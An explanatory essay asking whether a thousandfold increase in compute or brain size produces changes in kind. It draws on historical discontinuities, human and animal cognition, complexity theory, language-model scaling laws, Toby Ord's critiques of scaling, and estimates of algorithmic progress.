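The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the fastest ocean liners of a few years later, but it could travel only hundreds of feet. Aircraft then gained speed and range year by year. These gains did not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until an aeroplane could fly the 1,600 miles or so non-stop. By then aircraft were much faster than ships, so the record rose about fourfold at once. People could have seen this change coming by following the range of aircraft, but not by following the crossing record alone.

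Whether a jump appears depends on the measure. Over about a thousand years, the power of explosives per unit of weight rose from half that of TNT to twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons then reached about 4,500 times that of TNT, a jump of more than two-thousandfold. But Grace found that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than conventional bombs for the same amount of destruction. Military planners cared about power per unit of weight, and the jump in it changed how they thought about war.

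A large increase in scale can also achieve little. The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Its owners meant it to carry passengers to the Far East, but demand for the route was too low. It never filled its holds and lost money for years. Its most successful work was laying telegraph cable, including the Atlantic cable of 1866.

Important changes can also happen without a jump. AI Impacts found no jump in American deaths from syphilis when penicillin arrived. Penicillin was hardly more effective than the previous drug, but it was much less unpleasant to take, so people who would otherwise have gone without treatment got it. Grace's figures therefore measure how often progress is sudden, not how often it makes a qualitative difference.

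### A brain three times the size

Humans evolved brains about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, and only humans have writing, mathematics and aircraft. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, gives the volume of a chimpanzee's brain as 275 to 500 cubic centimetres. In a sample of 46 men, the range was 1,050 to 1,500. A thousandfold increase is more than six triplings. If one tripling led to all those abilities, it would be surprising if six more had no effect.

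Brain size alone cannot explain a qualitative change. An elephant's brain is about three times as heavy as a human's. The largest brain in Alexander's sample was over 40% bigger than the smallest, and no one supposes that the men differed qualitatively. Anyone who attributes a qualitative change to brain growth has to say which quantity grew and why it mattered.

Darwin wrote that the difference between human and animal minds was "one of degree and not of kind", but he also called it enormous, in a passage quoted by Penn (2011) in *why are we so odd?*. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue in *Darwin's mistake* that the difference is one of kind. In their view, animals notice how things look and the relations between them that they can perceive, but only humans reason about relations between relations, as when a child sees that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse.

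Much of their evidence comes from the details of experiments that animals seem to pass. In one, researchers showed two baboons and two people a set of sixteen icons that were either all the same or all different, and the subjects had to choose another set with the same property. Both species learned to do it. When the researchers then cut the first set to two icons, the people could still do the task, but the baboons did no better than chance on trials where the icons differed.

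Penn and colleagues infer that the baboons were judging how varied the display looked and had never grasped "same" and "different". Variety is usually measured as entropy, which is zero bits for a set of identical icons, four bits for sixteen different icons and only one bit for two different icons. One bit is harder to tell from zero than four bits is. The people treated a display as "different" if any of its icons differed.

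Cantlon and Piantadosi defend Darwin's view in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024). They define information capacity as the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts, such as memory, attention and learning. They propose that humans have more of it throughout the mind, mainly because the human cortex has more neurons, and that this one difference in degree produced the differences in kind. This also explains why elephants lack human intelligence despite the size of their brains, since an elephant's cortex has fewer neurons than a human's.

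Humans seem to have an advantage even in very simple tasks. In a task where food was hidden under the odd one out of three objects, monkeys needed about 3,500 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees about 2,200, and children aged three to five about 200. The rule has nothing to do with language or social life, so a special talent for either would not explain the gap. By one estimate that Cantlon and Piantadosi cite, human memory holds about 50 times as much as a baboon's.

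Cantlon and Piantadosi's argument for a threshold concerns how many items a mind can hold at once. Someone who can hold only three items of the sequence ABAB sees ABA or BAB, and neither shows that a pair is repeating. Someone who can hold four can see the pattern. They tested the idea with a computer model that searches for the shortest program to produce a given sequence. For very short sequences, no program was shorter than the sequence itself, so even a perfect learner could only memorise them. Once the model could use more than four or five items, it began to find rules that applied to new cases. In a test of remembered positions, baboons did better than chance only up to about four items, while humans managed six.

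Computer science has a proven result of the same type. A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of its input, can recognise only the patterns that some fixed amount of memory could handle. For example, it cannot check whether a string of any length consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, but a computer with enough extra memory can.

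The baboon experiment at first seems to conflict with this theory. If the baboons struggled because they lacked memory, two icons should have been easier than sixteen, but they were harder. Cantlon and Piantadosi could reply that matching one pair to another requires comparing four things at once, which is about the baboons' limit, and that an animal unable to hold them all in memory relies instead on how varied the display looks. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute. They also acknowledge that no one can yet measure information capacity directly across species.

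The gap between human and animal minds may also be sharp partly by accident. Suddendorf (2008), in *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies*, replies to Penn and colleagues that human minds look so separate because all of our closest relatives are extinct. *Homo erectus* had a brain larger than a chimpanzee's and smaller than a modern human's. If it were still alive, people might find it much harder to say where the difference in kind begins.

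### Did bigger brains do the work?

An obvious objection is that culture explains most of the difference between humans and other apes. A chimpanzee learns mainly from its own experience and from the few animals around it, whereas a person can learn from anyone who ever passed something on, so the amount there is to learn grows with the population and with time. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance comes from this sharing of information and not from individual intelligence (*What Makes Humans Smart?*, Harvard Magazine, 2023). Penn and colleagues quote other researchers who go further and hold that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have mental abilities not very different from those of other great apes.

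The history of writing supports the objection. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs*, a 2026 study, analysed sequences of marks that hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made on objects. The marks could encode about as much information as the earliest forerunner of cuneiform, which appeared in Mesopotamia a little over 5,000 years ago. If so, people had the capacity for writing some 35,000 years before anyone developed it, and brain size cannot account for the delay.

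Penn and colleagues think the gap between human and animal minds runs deeper than language and culture can explain. Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, accepts much of their evidence about animals but asks whether external systems of symbols might have produced the gap. Research on chimpanzees gives this idea some support. Chimpanzees that had learned tokens for "same" and "different" were better at comparing relations than those that had not, with no change in their brains.

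However, apes gain much less from such help than children do. In one study, a bonobo and a child had similar language training from an early age. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 units of meaning to 3.2, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo could follow a spoken request to put a ball on some pine needles, but struggled when asked to hand over both the peas and the sweet potatoes. I think a larger mental capacity most likely made human culture possible, and culture then produced most of the visible change. If so, a modest increase in brainpower had large effects because it opened up another source of growth, and a further increase of the same size might not do so.

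Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has a different reason for doubting that we can learn much about AI from human evolution. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he argued that AI is more likely to advance gradually than in a sudden leap. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* quotes his reply to people who cite human evolution against this view. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or building a culture, so they were far worse at these things than their brains might have allowed, and simple changes could bring a huge improvement. Companies, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful at every stage, so they would normally find such easy improvements early and build a weaker version first.

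The strength of this argument depends on how directly developers train AI for the abilities they want. They train directly when they reward a model for writing programs that work. But a language model first learns to predict text, and like a chimpanzee's daily life, that task differs from the work people later find the model can do.

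## Why might a thousandfold gain in resources buy little ability?

Even if the resources behind AI grow a thousandfold, its ability may improve only a little. In many fields, ability rises only with the logarithm of resources, as the capability scores of language models do. Each tenfold increase in resources then adds the same amount of ability, so a thousandfold increase adds that amount three times. Adding it three more times takes a million times the original resources.

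### Problems that outgrow the computer

The starkest cases come from computational complexity theory, the study of how much work a problem takes as it gets bigger. When a computer simulates a set of simple quantum particles exactly, each added particle doubles how many numbers it has to track. A thousandfold gain in computing power is about ten doublings, so a laboratory that could simulate 40 particles could then simulate 50.

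For other problems, the computation needed grows more slowly. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the width of the boxes takes about eight times the computation, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022). If computation grows as the cube of the resolution, a thousandfold increase makes the boxes a tenth as wide. The European forecasting centre's boxes, which were 9 kilometres across in 2016, would shrink to 0.9 kilometres.

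| How the work grows | What a thousandfold gain in computing buys |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the problem's size | A problem 1,000 times as large |
| As the square of its size | A problem 32 times as large |
| As the cube of its size | A problem 10 times as large |
| Doubles with each added element | 10 more elements |
| Grows tenfold with each added element | 3 more elements |

Chess resembles the last row. If each player has ten possible moves at every turn, a program that looks four moves ahead has 10,000 positions to consider, and each further move multiplies that number by ten. A thousandfold gain in resources therefore lets it look three moves further.

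The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue that AI will not improve explosively. Chemists get trillions of times more computing power per dollar than they did in the 1950s, but simulating molecules is still hard. Gwern Branwen quotes the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* and replies that the steep growth in computing time usually applies to exact answers in the worst case. The standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. No known method is guaranteed to solve it quickly. Yet people have found the exact answer for a set of 85,900 cities, and a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05% of the shortest possible, a gap that would matter little to a delivery firm.

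Gwern's answer works for problems where an approximate solution is good enough, but not for guessing an encryption key, because an almost correct key won't decrypt the message.

### Chess, weather and three other fields

To measure how much extra computing power had improved performance, Thompson and colleagues collected records of both in five fields, some going back to the 1950s. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The third column below shows their result multiplied by three.

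| Field and measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per thousandfold | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (rating points) | 242 | 726 | 88% |
| Go (rating points) | 246 | 738 | 49% |
| Three-day temperature forecasts (average error) | −0.33 °F | −1 °F | 94% |
| Protein folding (match to the real shape, out of 100) | 6.7 | 20 | 87% |
| BP's offshore drilling (success rate, in percentage points) | 43 | 129 | 85% |

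The protein figure is based on only five programs. The oil figure cannot hold over a thousandfold range, since no success rate can rise by 129 percentage points. It also leaves out a steady loss of 14 percentage points a year as BP used up the easier sites.

A larger problem is that software improved over the same years as hardware, so anyone who fits a line to the historical data will credit computing power with some of the programmers' work. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have shown by experiment that computing helps. Forecasters, for instance, can learn what a machine twice as fast would do by letting a one-hour calculation run for two hours. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program would have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue,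 to beat him a few years later. Such a large gain from software is hard to reconcile with their finding that computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess strength. Deep Blue's designers expected 200 points from a tenfold gain in speed, somewhat less than 242.

Chess ratings convert directly into results. If one player is rated *d* points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

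$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

At 242 rating points per tenfold increase in computing power, each doubling is worth 73 points, and ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, are worth about 730. Under the formula, a program with that advantage would score 98.5 points in every 100 games against its opponent, or 97 on the Deep Blue team's estimate. The 730-point gap is larger than the 665 points between the best program of 2021 and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating, the highest any human had reached.

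Whether a gain of 730 rating points is a change in kind depends on the starting point. A beginner's chess program rated 800 would reach 1,530 and still lose to strong club players. One rated 2,200, about master strength, would reach 2,930 and beat every human, which machines once could not do. A program already at 3,500 would only beat other programs more often.

The rating scale also makes the gain look smaller because it is logarithmic. Every 400 rating points multiplies the ratio of game points won to game points lost by ten. Measured by that ratio, a thousandfold gain in computing power turns an even match into one of about 66 to 1, which means the ratio grows roughly as the 0.6th power of computing power.

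Weather forecasts improved more modestly. The average error three days ahead fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017, and a thousandfold gain in computing accounts for about one degree of such a fall. By the same fits, one degree is roughly the difference in error between a three-day forecast and a five-day one, so a thousandfold gain gives people about two more days of warning at the same accuracy. Forecasters also want a model with boxes one kilometre across and more detail in other respects, partly to represent mountain ranges properly. That would take about 2,000 times the computing power, so a thousandfold gain would provide about half of what they need.

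### Two formulas for language models

For language models, the best-studied output is loss. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and found that, with a well-chosen model size and enough data, loss *L* falls with training compute *C* as

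$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

A thousandfold increase multiplies loss by 1,000<sup>−0.05</sup>, or 0.71, which is a 29% reduction. The formula has no lower limit, but Kaplan and colleagues noted that loss must level off before it reaches zero.

Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues put such a limit into the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). People call their result the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained to test it:

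$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of training tokens. The floor *E* is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because a sentence can nearly always continue in more than one way. When developers divide their compute between size and data in the best proportion, the excess over the floor shrinks as

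$$L - E \propto C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The original values give an exponent of about 0.155, so a thousandfold increase leaves 34% of the excess. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed the data from a published chart and found that the fitting program had stopped too early. They were suspicious because margins of error as narrow as those reported would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team probably did fewer than 500. The corrected exponent is 0.178, which leaves 29%.

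The cuts of 29% and about two-thirds are consistent, because the first applies to the whole loss and the second only to the part above the floor. At a loss of 2.6, within the range of the Chinchilla experiments, the part above the floor is about 30% of the total, so an exponent of 0.178 on that part looks like one of about 0.05 on the whole loss. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that fitting the Chinchilla data without a floor gives 0.05, the same as in 2020. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that leaving out the floor can make exponents look less than half their real size.

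The two formulas give different predictions when extrapolated. Under the corrected Chinchilla fit, the Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a loss of 1.97, against a floor of 1.82. A thousandfold increase in compute would lower the loss to 1.86, a drop of only 6%. The typical probability assigned to the correct next token would rise from 13.9% to 15.5%, and even a perfect model would reach only 16.2%. A 29% cut from the same starting point would give a loss of 1.40, well below the supposed floor.

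For a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2020 work recommended a model about 155 times as large and only 6 or 7 times as much data, while the 2022 Chinchilla work recommended increasing both about 32-fold. Developers now often follow neither recommendation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that they train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla rule suggests because small models are cheaper to run, even though this gives a higher loss for the same training budget.

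More recent fits make the returns on compute look worse than the Chinchilla law did. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, let model size and data affect each other:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

They tested the formula on two sets of training runs, an existing one called Farseer and one of their own. On their own runs, it predicted the loss of models well beyond the fitted range to within 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla form. On Farseer, the two were about equally accurate that far beyond the fitted range.

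*Logarithmic-time Schedules* finds that a single slope doesn't fit the loss, which first falls steeply and then much more slowly, with an exponent of about 0.03. Its largest run used less than a hundredth of the compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, so this fit offers little evidence about the largest models. The paper also took points from OpenAI's published chart for GPT-4, which covers some ten orders of magnitude of compute, and found an exponent of 0.12 for the part of the loss above its floor.

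| Fit | What shrinks | Exponent | Share left after a thousandfold increase | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Total loss | 0.050 | 71% | 1 million times |
| Chinchilla, original | Excess loss | 0.155 | 34% | 88 times |
| Chinchilla, corrected | Excess loss | 0.178 | 29% | 49 times |
| GPT-4 chart | Excess loss | 0.120 | 44% | about 320 times |
| *Skaling*, own runs | Excess loss | 0.105 | 48% | about 740 times |
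| *Skaling*, Farseer runs | Excess loss | 0.072 | 61% | about 15,000 times |

The rows are not fully comparable because each fit has its own floor. On the Farseer runs, Videau and colleagues got a floor of 0.03, while the Chinchilla form gave 0.45. They don't believe the true floor is close to zero. None of their runs was large enough for the loss to level off, so they could not tell a low floor with a slow decline from a high floor with a fast one. So nobody knows how much of today's loss more compute could remove. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating a scaling law as a description of the measured range, not as a universal theorem.

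### Ord on the price of progress

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used these numbers to argue against expecting much from scale. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he calculated from the 2020 formula that halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup>, or about a million, times as much compute. Most people would consider a project a failure if it needed a million times the resources to halve its errors. The steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute, so a thousandfold increase amounts to about 1.6 such steps.

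The figure of a million depends on counting the unavoidable uncertainty of language as error. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord described it as the increase in compute needed to halve the remaining error. If that means only the error above the unavoidable minimum, halving it takes less than 100 times the compute according to the Chinchilla fits, and between several hundred and 15,000 times according to the newer *Skaling* fits. These are still large increases, but a thousandfold gain would be enough under most of these estimates.

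Ord also examined reasoning models. OpenAI's charts for o1, the first of them, show accuracy on a mathematics contest rising in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step in accuracy takes more compute than the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) gives an extreme case. On a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI, the most expensive version of OpenAI's o3 used more than a thousand times as much compute per puzzle as the cheapest version of o1. Running it cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while an untrained person would have solved one for $3. A few months later, Ord (2025) pointed out that the cost estimate for a cheaper version of o3 had risen tenfold, which would presumably bring the expensive version to $30,000 per puzzle.

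Developers can also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which they reward a model for correct answers during training. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that letting a model reason 100 times as long typically raises its score on a test from 20% to 80%, while the same improvement through reinforcement learning takes 10,000 times the compute. He also estimates that a step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 takes roughly 100 times the compute in pretraining, where a model learns to predict text, 1,000 times the reasoning, or a million times the reinforcement learning. On those figures, a thousandfold increase would produce one and a half such steps through pretraining, one through reasoning, or half a step through reinforcement learning.

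Scaling up reinforcement learning was nevertheless cheap at first, because developers had spent so little on it. When it cost 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raised the total cost of training by only about 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimated in October 2025 that reinforcement learning had already grown a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and that another millionfold increase was infeasible. Developers could still have models reason for longer, but that raises the cost of every answer.

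Ord concluded that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence. Progress on Epoch AI's capability index did not slow afterwards. Longer reasoning and better methods may explain some of that progress, so it doesn't refute the arithmetic. But it suggests, as Ord had said earlier in the year, that progress can be fast even when returns on each unit of compute are poor.

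A similar argument uses test scores instead of loss. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that each further tenfold increase in compute adds only 1 to 2 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, so a thousandfold increase would add 3 to 6. But the fitted curve levels off near 95%, so much of the slowdown comes from the test's ceiling.

### Why a small drop in loss can matter

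Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little effect on whether a model completes a task. A model that writes a long calculation fluently but gets one digit wrong has a low loss even though its answer is wrong. If more training corrects the digit, the loss hardly changes.

Errors also compound. A model that makes a fatal mistake on 1% of its steps has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task. If the error rate falls to a third of that, the model has the same chance of finishing a task of about 208 steps. Gwern gives a similar example from chess, in which a program that would win 94% of its games against Carlsen would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

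The link that Ho and colleagues found between capability and time horizon implies a much larger effect. The time horizon rises exponentially with the capability score, which offsets the score's logarithmic growth with compute. A thousandfold increase in compute could therefore lengthen the time horizon about 70-fold, or between 19-fold and 175-fold across the range of slopes they found. If mistakes fell only in proportion to the excess loss, which drops to perhaps a third or a half of its earlier level, the reduction in compounding errors would not explain the whole gain. Part of the rest may come from abilities that appear once loss is low enough. The link is also a correlation across models that differed in training methods as well as compute, so it may overstate the effect of compute alone.

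Brains are a rough parallel. By Gwern's figures, a human has about 86 billion neurons, some 1,200 times as many as a house mouse, which has about 71 million. Each added neuron probably added less ability than the one before, but the total difference in ability between the two animals is vast. Brain size alone does not explain that difference, since elephants have larger brains than humans.

Better methods can change how much ability extra resources bring. Chess programmers found one such method, alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. At best, it halves the exponent in the amount of computation needed to look ahead, so a thousandfold increase in compute lets a program look six extra moves ahead instead of three. If a new training method doubled the exponent in the 2020 scaling law from 0.05 to 0.1, a thousandfold increase in compute would halve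 the loss instead of cutting it by 29%.

Ord argued that algorithmic progress in AI had not steepened the curve, and had only reduced the compute needed at every level of performance by the same factor. That is mostly right. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed recent refinements from a small language model one at a time, and found that most had saved less than half the compute without changing the slope. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) also says that such one-off savings are more common than changes in slope, but reports that enlarging a model during training can steepen the curve.

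The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is a big exception. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Their largest models had only 29 million parameters, so the size of the advantage for modern systems is an extrapolation. If the pattern holds at larger scales, some of what looks like a gain from better methods arrives only when developers also have more compute. A thousandfold increase in compute would then add more ability than a formula that assumes a fixed design predicts, provided someone finds another design as good.

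Falling costs can sustain progress even if they don't change how steeply returns diminish. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that developers can keep moving along a curve of diminishing returns as long as hardware, software and methods keep making each step affordable. Ord expected the cost of o3's puzzle-solving to fall about fourfold a year, so a thousandfold drop would take five years. Roodman and Bye later measured a 13-fold annual drop for other benchmarks. At that rate, a thousandfold drop would take less than three years.

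Ord also accepted that the practical effects of AI might grow much faster than its scores, in which case a company could rationally pay the rising bills. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* makes the same point about a single answer. Few people would pay $100,000 for a reply slightly better than a $100 one, but the more expensive reply would be cheap if it solved an open research problem that the $100 one could not.

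## Has scale alone given AI new abilities?

Scaling laws predict how far a model's loss will fall, but not which abilities the model will gain. Some researchers still expected larger models to acquire new abilities without any new design, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, seemed to prove them right.

### The scaling hypothesis

The best-known statement of this view is Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020). In its strong form, the hypothesis is that once researchers have a design they can enlarge fairly uniformly, they only need to train ever larger versions of it. More sophisticated behaviour will follow, because it is the easiest way to do well on everything in the training data. In the weak form, which Gwern attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, researchers also need very large systems but have to invent the parts one at a time.

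Gwern's argument is about what a model must learn to predict text well. A model that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character, and one that has learned how common each letter is has a loss of about 5. At about 2, a model's sentences start to make sense. After that, errors are rarer and harder to fix. For example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" instead of guessing lowers the loss by less than 0.02 bits. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, and thinks the last few tenths of a bit require most of what people call reasoning.

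There are 810,000 ways to add two three-digit numbers. A model that memorised them would need more room for every sum, whereas a general method of addition takes the same room however many sums there are. Given enough varied text, predicting with the general method takes less room than memorising. Gwern had long doubted that this would work in practice, because it might need more text than exists, or models might go on absorbing facts without ever learning to reason.

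In *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) drew a related conclusion from the history of AI. Researchers repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first and then stopped helping. Simpler methods that could use more computation overtook those programs. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

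Neither essay supports a literal reading of "alone." Sutton recommends two methods, search and learning, because they keep improving as computation grows. The strong form of Gwern's hypothesis applies only after someone has found a design that scales. A pocket calculator has no such design, so making it a thousand times faster is a poor test of the hypothesis. A fair test is to scale up a method that can use more computation and check whether it can do anything new.

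### From GPT-2 to GPT-3

OpenAI came close to running that test between 2019 and 2020. At the time, developers usually trained a language model further on thousands of examples of each task they wanted it to do. GPT-2 could do some tasks without this extra training, but often badly. It correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a set of queries people had typed into Google.

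| | GPT-2 (2019) | GPT-3 (2020) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | 175 billion | 117 |
| Training text collected | 40 gigabytes | at least 570 gigabytes | at least 14 |
| Training compute, in operations | about 4.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | about 70 |
| Natural Questions answered correctly | 4% | 29.9% | about 7 |

GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives a model to continue. A user might write several English phrases with their French translations, then one more English phrase, and GPT-3 would supply the French without any change to its parameters. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown, Benjamin Mann and colleagues found that GPT-3 correctly answered 14.6% of questions in the Natural Questions benchmark with no examples, 23.0% with one, and 29.9% with as many as the prompt could usefully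 hold. A smaller model given extra training for the task reached 36.6%.

*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes this kind of learning as "mostly absent" in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants at a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that larger models and more data were enough to produce this learning. It also let more people put a model to a new use, since writing ten examples takes minutes and needs no training run.

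The two models also differed in design and training data, however. In some layers of GPT-3, each token could draw only on a limited set of earlier tokens, which saves computation. GPT-3 could also read twice as much text at once, so more examples fitted in the prompt. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered a much larger collection of web pages, removed near-duplicates, and added books and Wikipedia.

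A second experiment removes most of these differences. Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the GPT-3 design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens from the same mixture of text. The largest had 1,400 times the parameters of the smallest and took roughly 1,400 times the compute to train, so the experiment is close to a direct test of a thousandfold increase.

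One of their tasks was LAMBADA, in which a model reads a passage and predicts its last word. The researchers put several solved examples in the prompt to show that the answer had to be a single word. The examples lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points but raised the largest model's by 10, to 86%. Larger models also benefited more from examples on most tasks. Since the models differed in little except size, size must have caused most of the difference.

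Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks it had seen in training. A software bug left some test questions in the training text, including a significant minority of LAMBADA, though their checks suggested that this barely affected the LAMBADA result. Even the largest model did poorly on some tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. A thousandfold increase brought some new abilities but not others, and Gwern knew of nobody who had made a numerical prediction of when learning from examples would arrive.

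### What each thousandfold increase brought

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown a thousandfold about three times since 2012, when training the vision system AlexNet took roughly 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations. The dates below are approximate.

| Period | Compute of the largest runs at the end | What AI could newly do | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–2016 | 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations | Beat professional Go players | Neural networks combined with search |
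| 2016–2020 | 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | Learn a task from a few examples in a prompt | The transformer replaced older designs |
| 2020–2025 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Follow instructions in conversation, write working programs and solve hard mathematics problems | Reinforcement learning, first from human ratings and then on problems with checkable answers |

Each period brought what looks like a change in kind, but each also brought a change in method, so the history alone can't show how much came from scale. It does show that compute is not enough to give a system broad abilities. In 2017 DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, with about half as much compute as GPT-3 later took. It became far better than any human at Go but could do nothing else. GPT-3, which learned from text instead, could translate, do simple arithmetic and answer trivia questions.

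### How researchers measure better methods

Better methods can also add ability without more scale. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-20b, a model OpenAI released in 2025, did much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of academic knowledge despite using about the same training compute.

They can also make old abilities cheap. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2, while a program called nanochat now trains an equally good model for $73, about a 600th of the price. By the post's rough estimate, cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, better learning algorithms by 5, tuning the software to the machines by 2.5, and better data by 8.

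Researchers often estimate the rate of algorithmic progress by finding the models that reached a given level of performance with the least training compute at each date, then drawing a line through them. If the compute needed falls from 900 units to 100 in two years, methods have improved threefold a year. Others fit a statistical model to performance, compute and release date. A widely cited 2024 study by Anson Ho and others used the second method and estimated that progress in language models was about threefold a year up to 2023.

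*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found much faster progress than the 2024 study. It drew lines through models from 2023 to 2025 at several levels of performance. It estimated progress at 16-fold a year from the median line and 60-fold from a weighted average. Unlike the 2024 study, it counted improvements from post-training, the further training that follows text prediction.

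The analysis measures catch-up, or how little compute later models need to reach a level that another model has already reached. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so fast catch-up does not show that the first model to reach a level could have done so with as little compute.

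All these rates are uncertain. Ho found estimates ranging from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year, partly because some trend lines are based on only a few models. MIRI's forecast for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

### Why scale and method are hard to separate

A method can also be worth more to a developer who has more compute. Suppose the part of the loss above its floor falls as *C*<sup>−*p*</sup> with an old method and as *C*<sup>−*q*</sup> with a new one. A developer who spends compute *C* on the new method would have needed *M* times as much with the old one to do as well, where

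$$M \propto C^{\,q/p-1}$$

If the exponents are equal, *M* is constant and the new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. If *p* is 0.08 and *q* is 0.10, *M* grows as *C*<sup>0.25</sup>, so a thousandfold increase in compute makes the new method's advantage 5.6 times as large.

Gundlach and colleagues found this pattern when they compared the transformer with the older LSTM, and they extended their measurements to the training budgets of 2023. At those budgets, they estimate that methods had improved about 3,360-fold since 2012. The change from the LSTM to the transformer accounts for a factor of 352, a better balance between model size and data for a factor of 3.7, and everything else they counted for about 2.6. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms. For small models, they estimate a total improvement of less than 100-fold.

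This affects what the usual estimates mean. Suppose the transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times as large at 2025 budgets as at 2018 budgets. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* points out that a study would then record a tenfold improvement in methods over those years even if nobody had invented anything after 2018. Developers would have been getting more out of the transformer by spending more.

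Gwern thought that older designs such as the LSTM would probably have worked too, because the transformer's main advantage was efficiency. But if they needed hundreds of times as much compute, no developer in 2023 could have afforded to train one that matched the transformers of the time. Greater efficiency can therefore determine what is possible in practice. The factor is uncertain because the estimate extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond the LSTM experiments.

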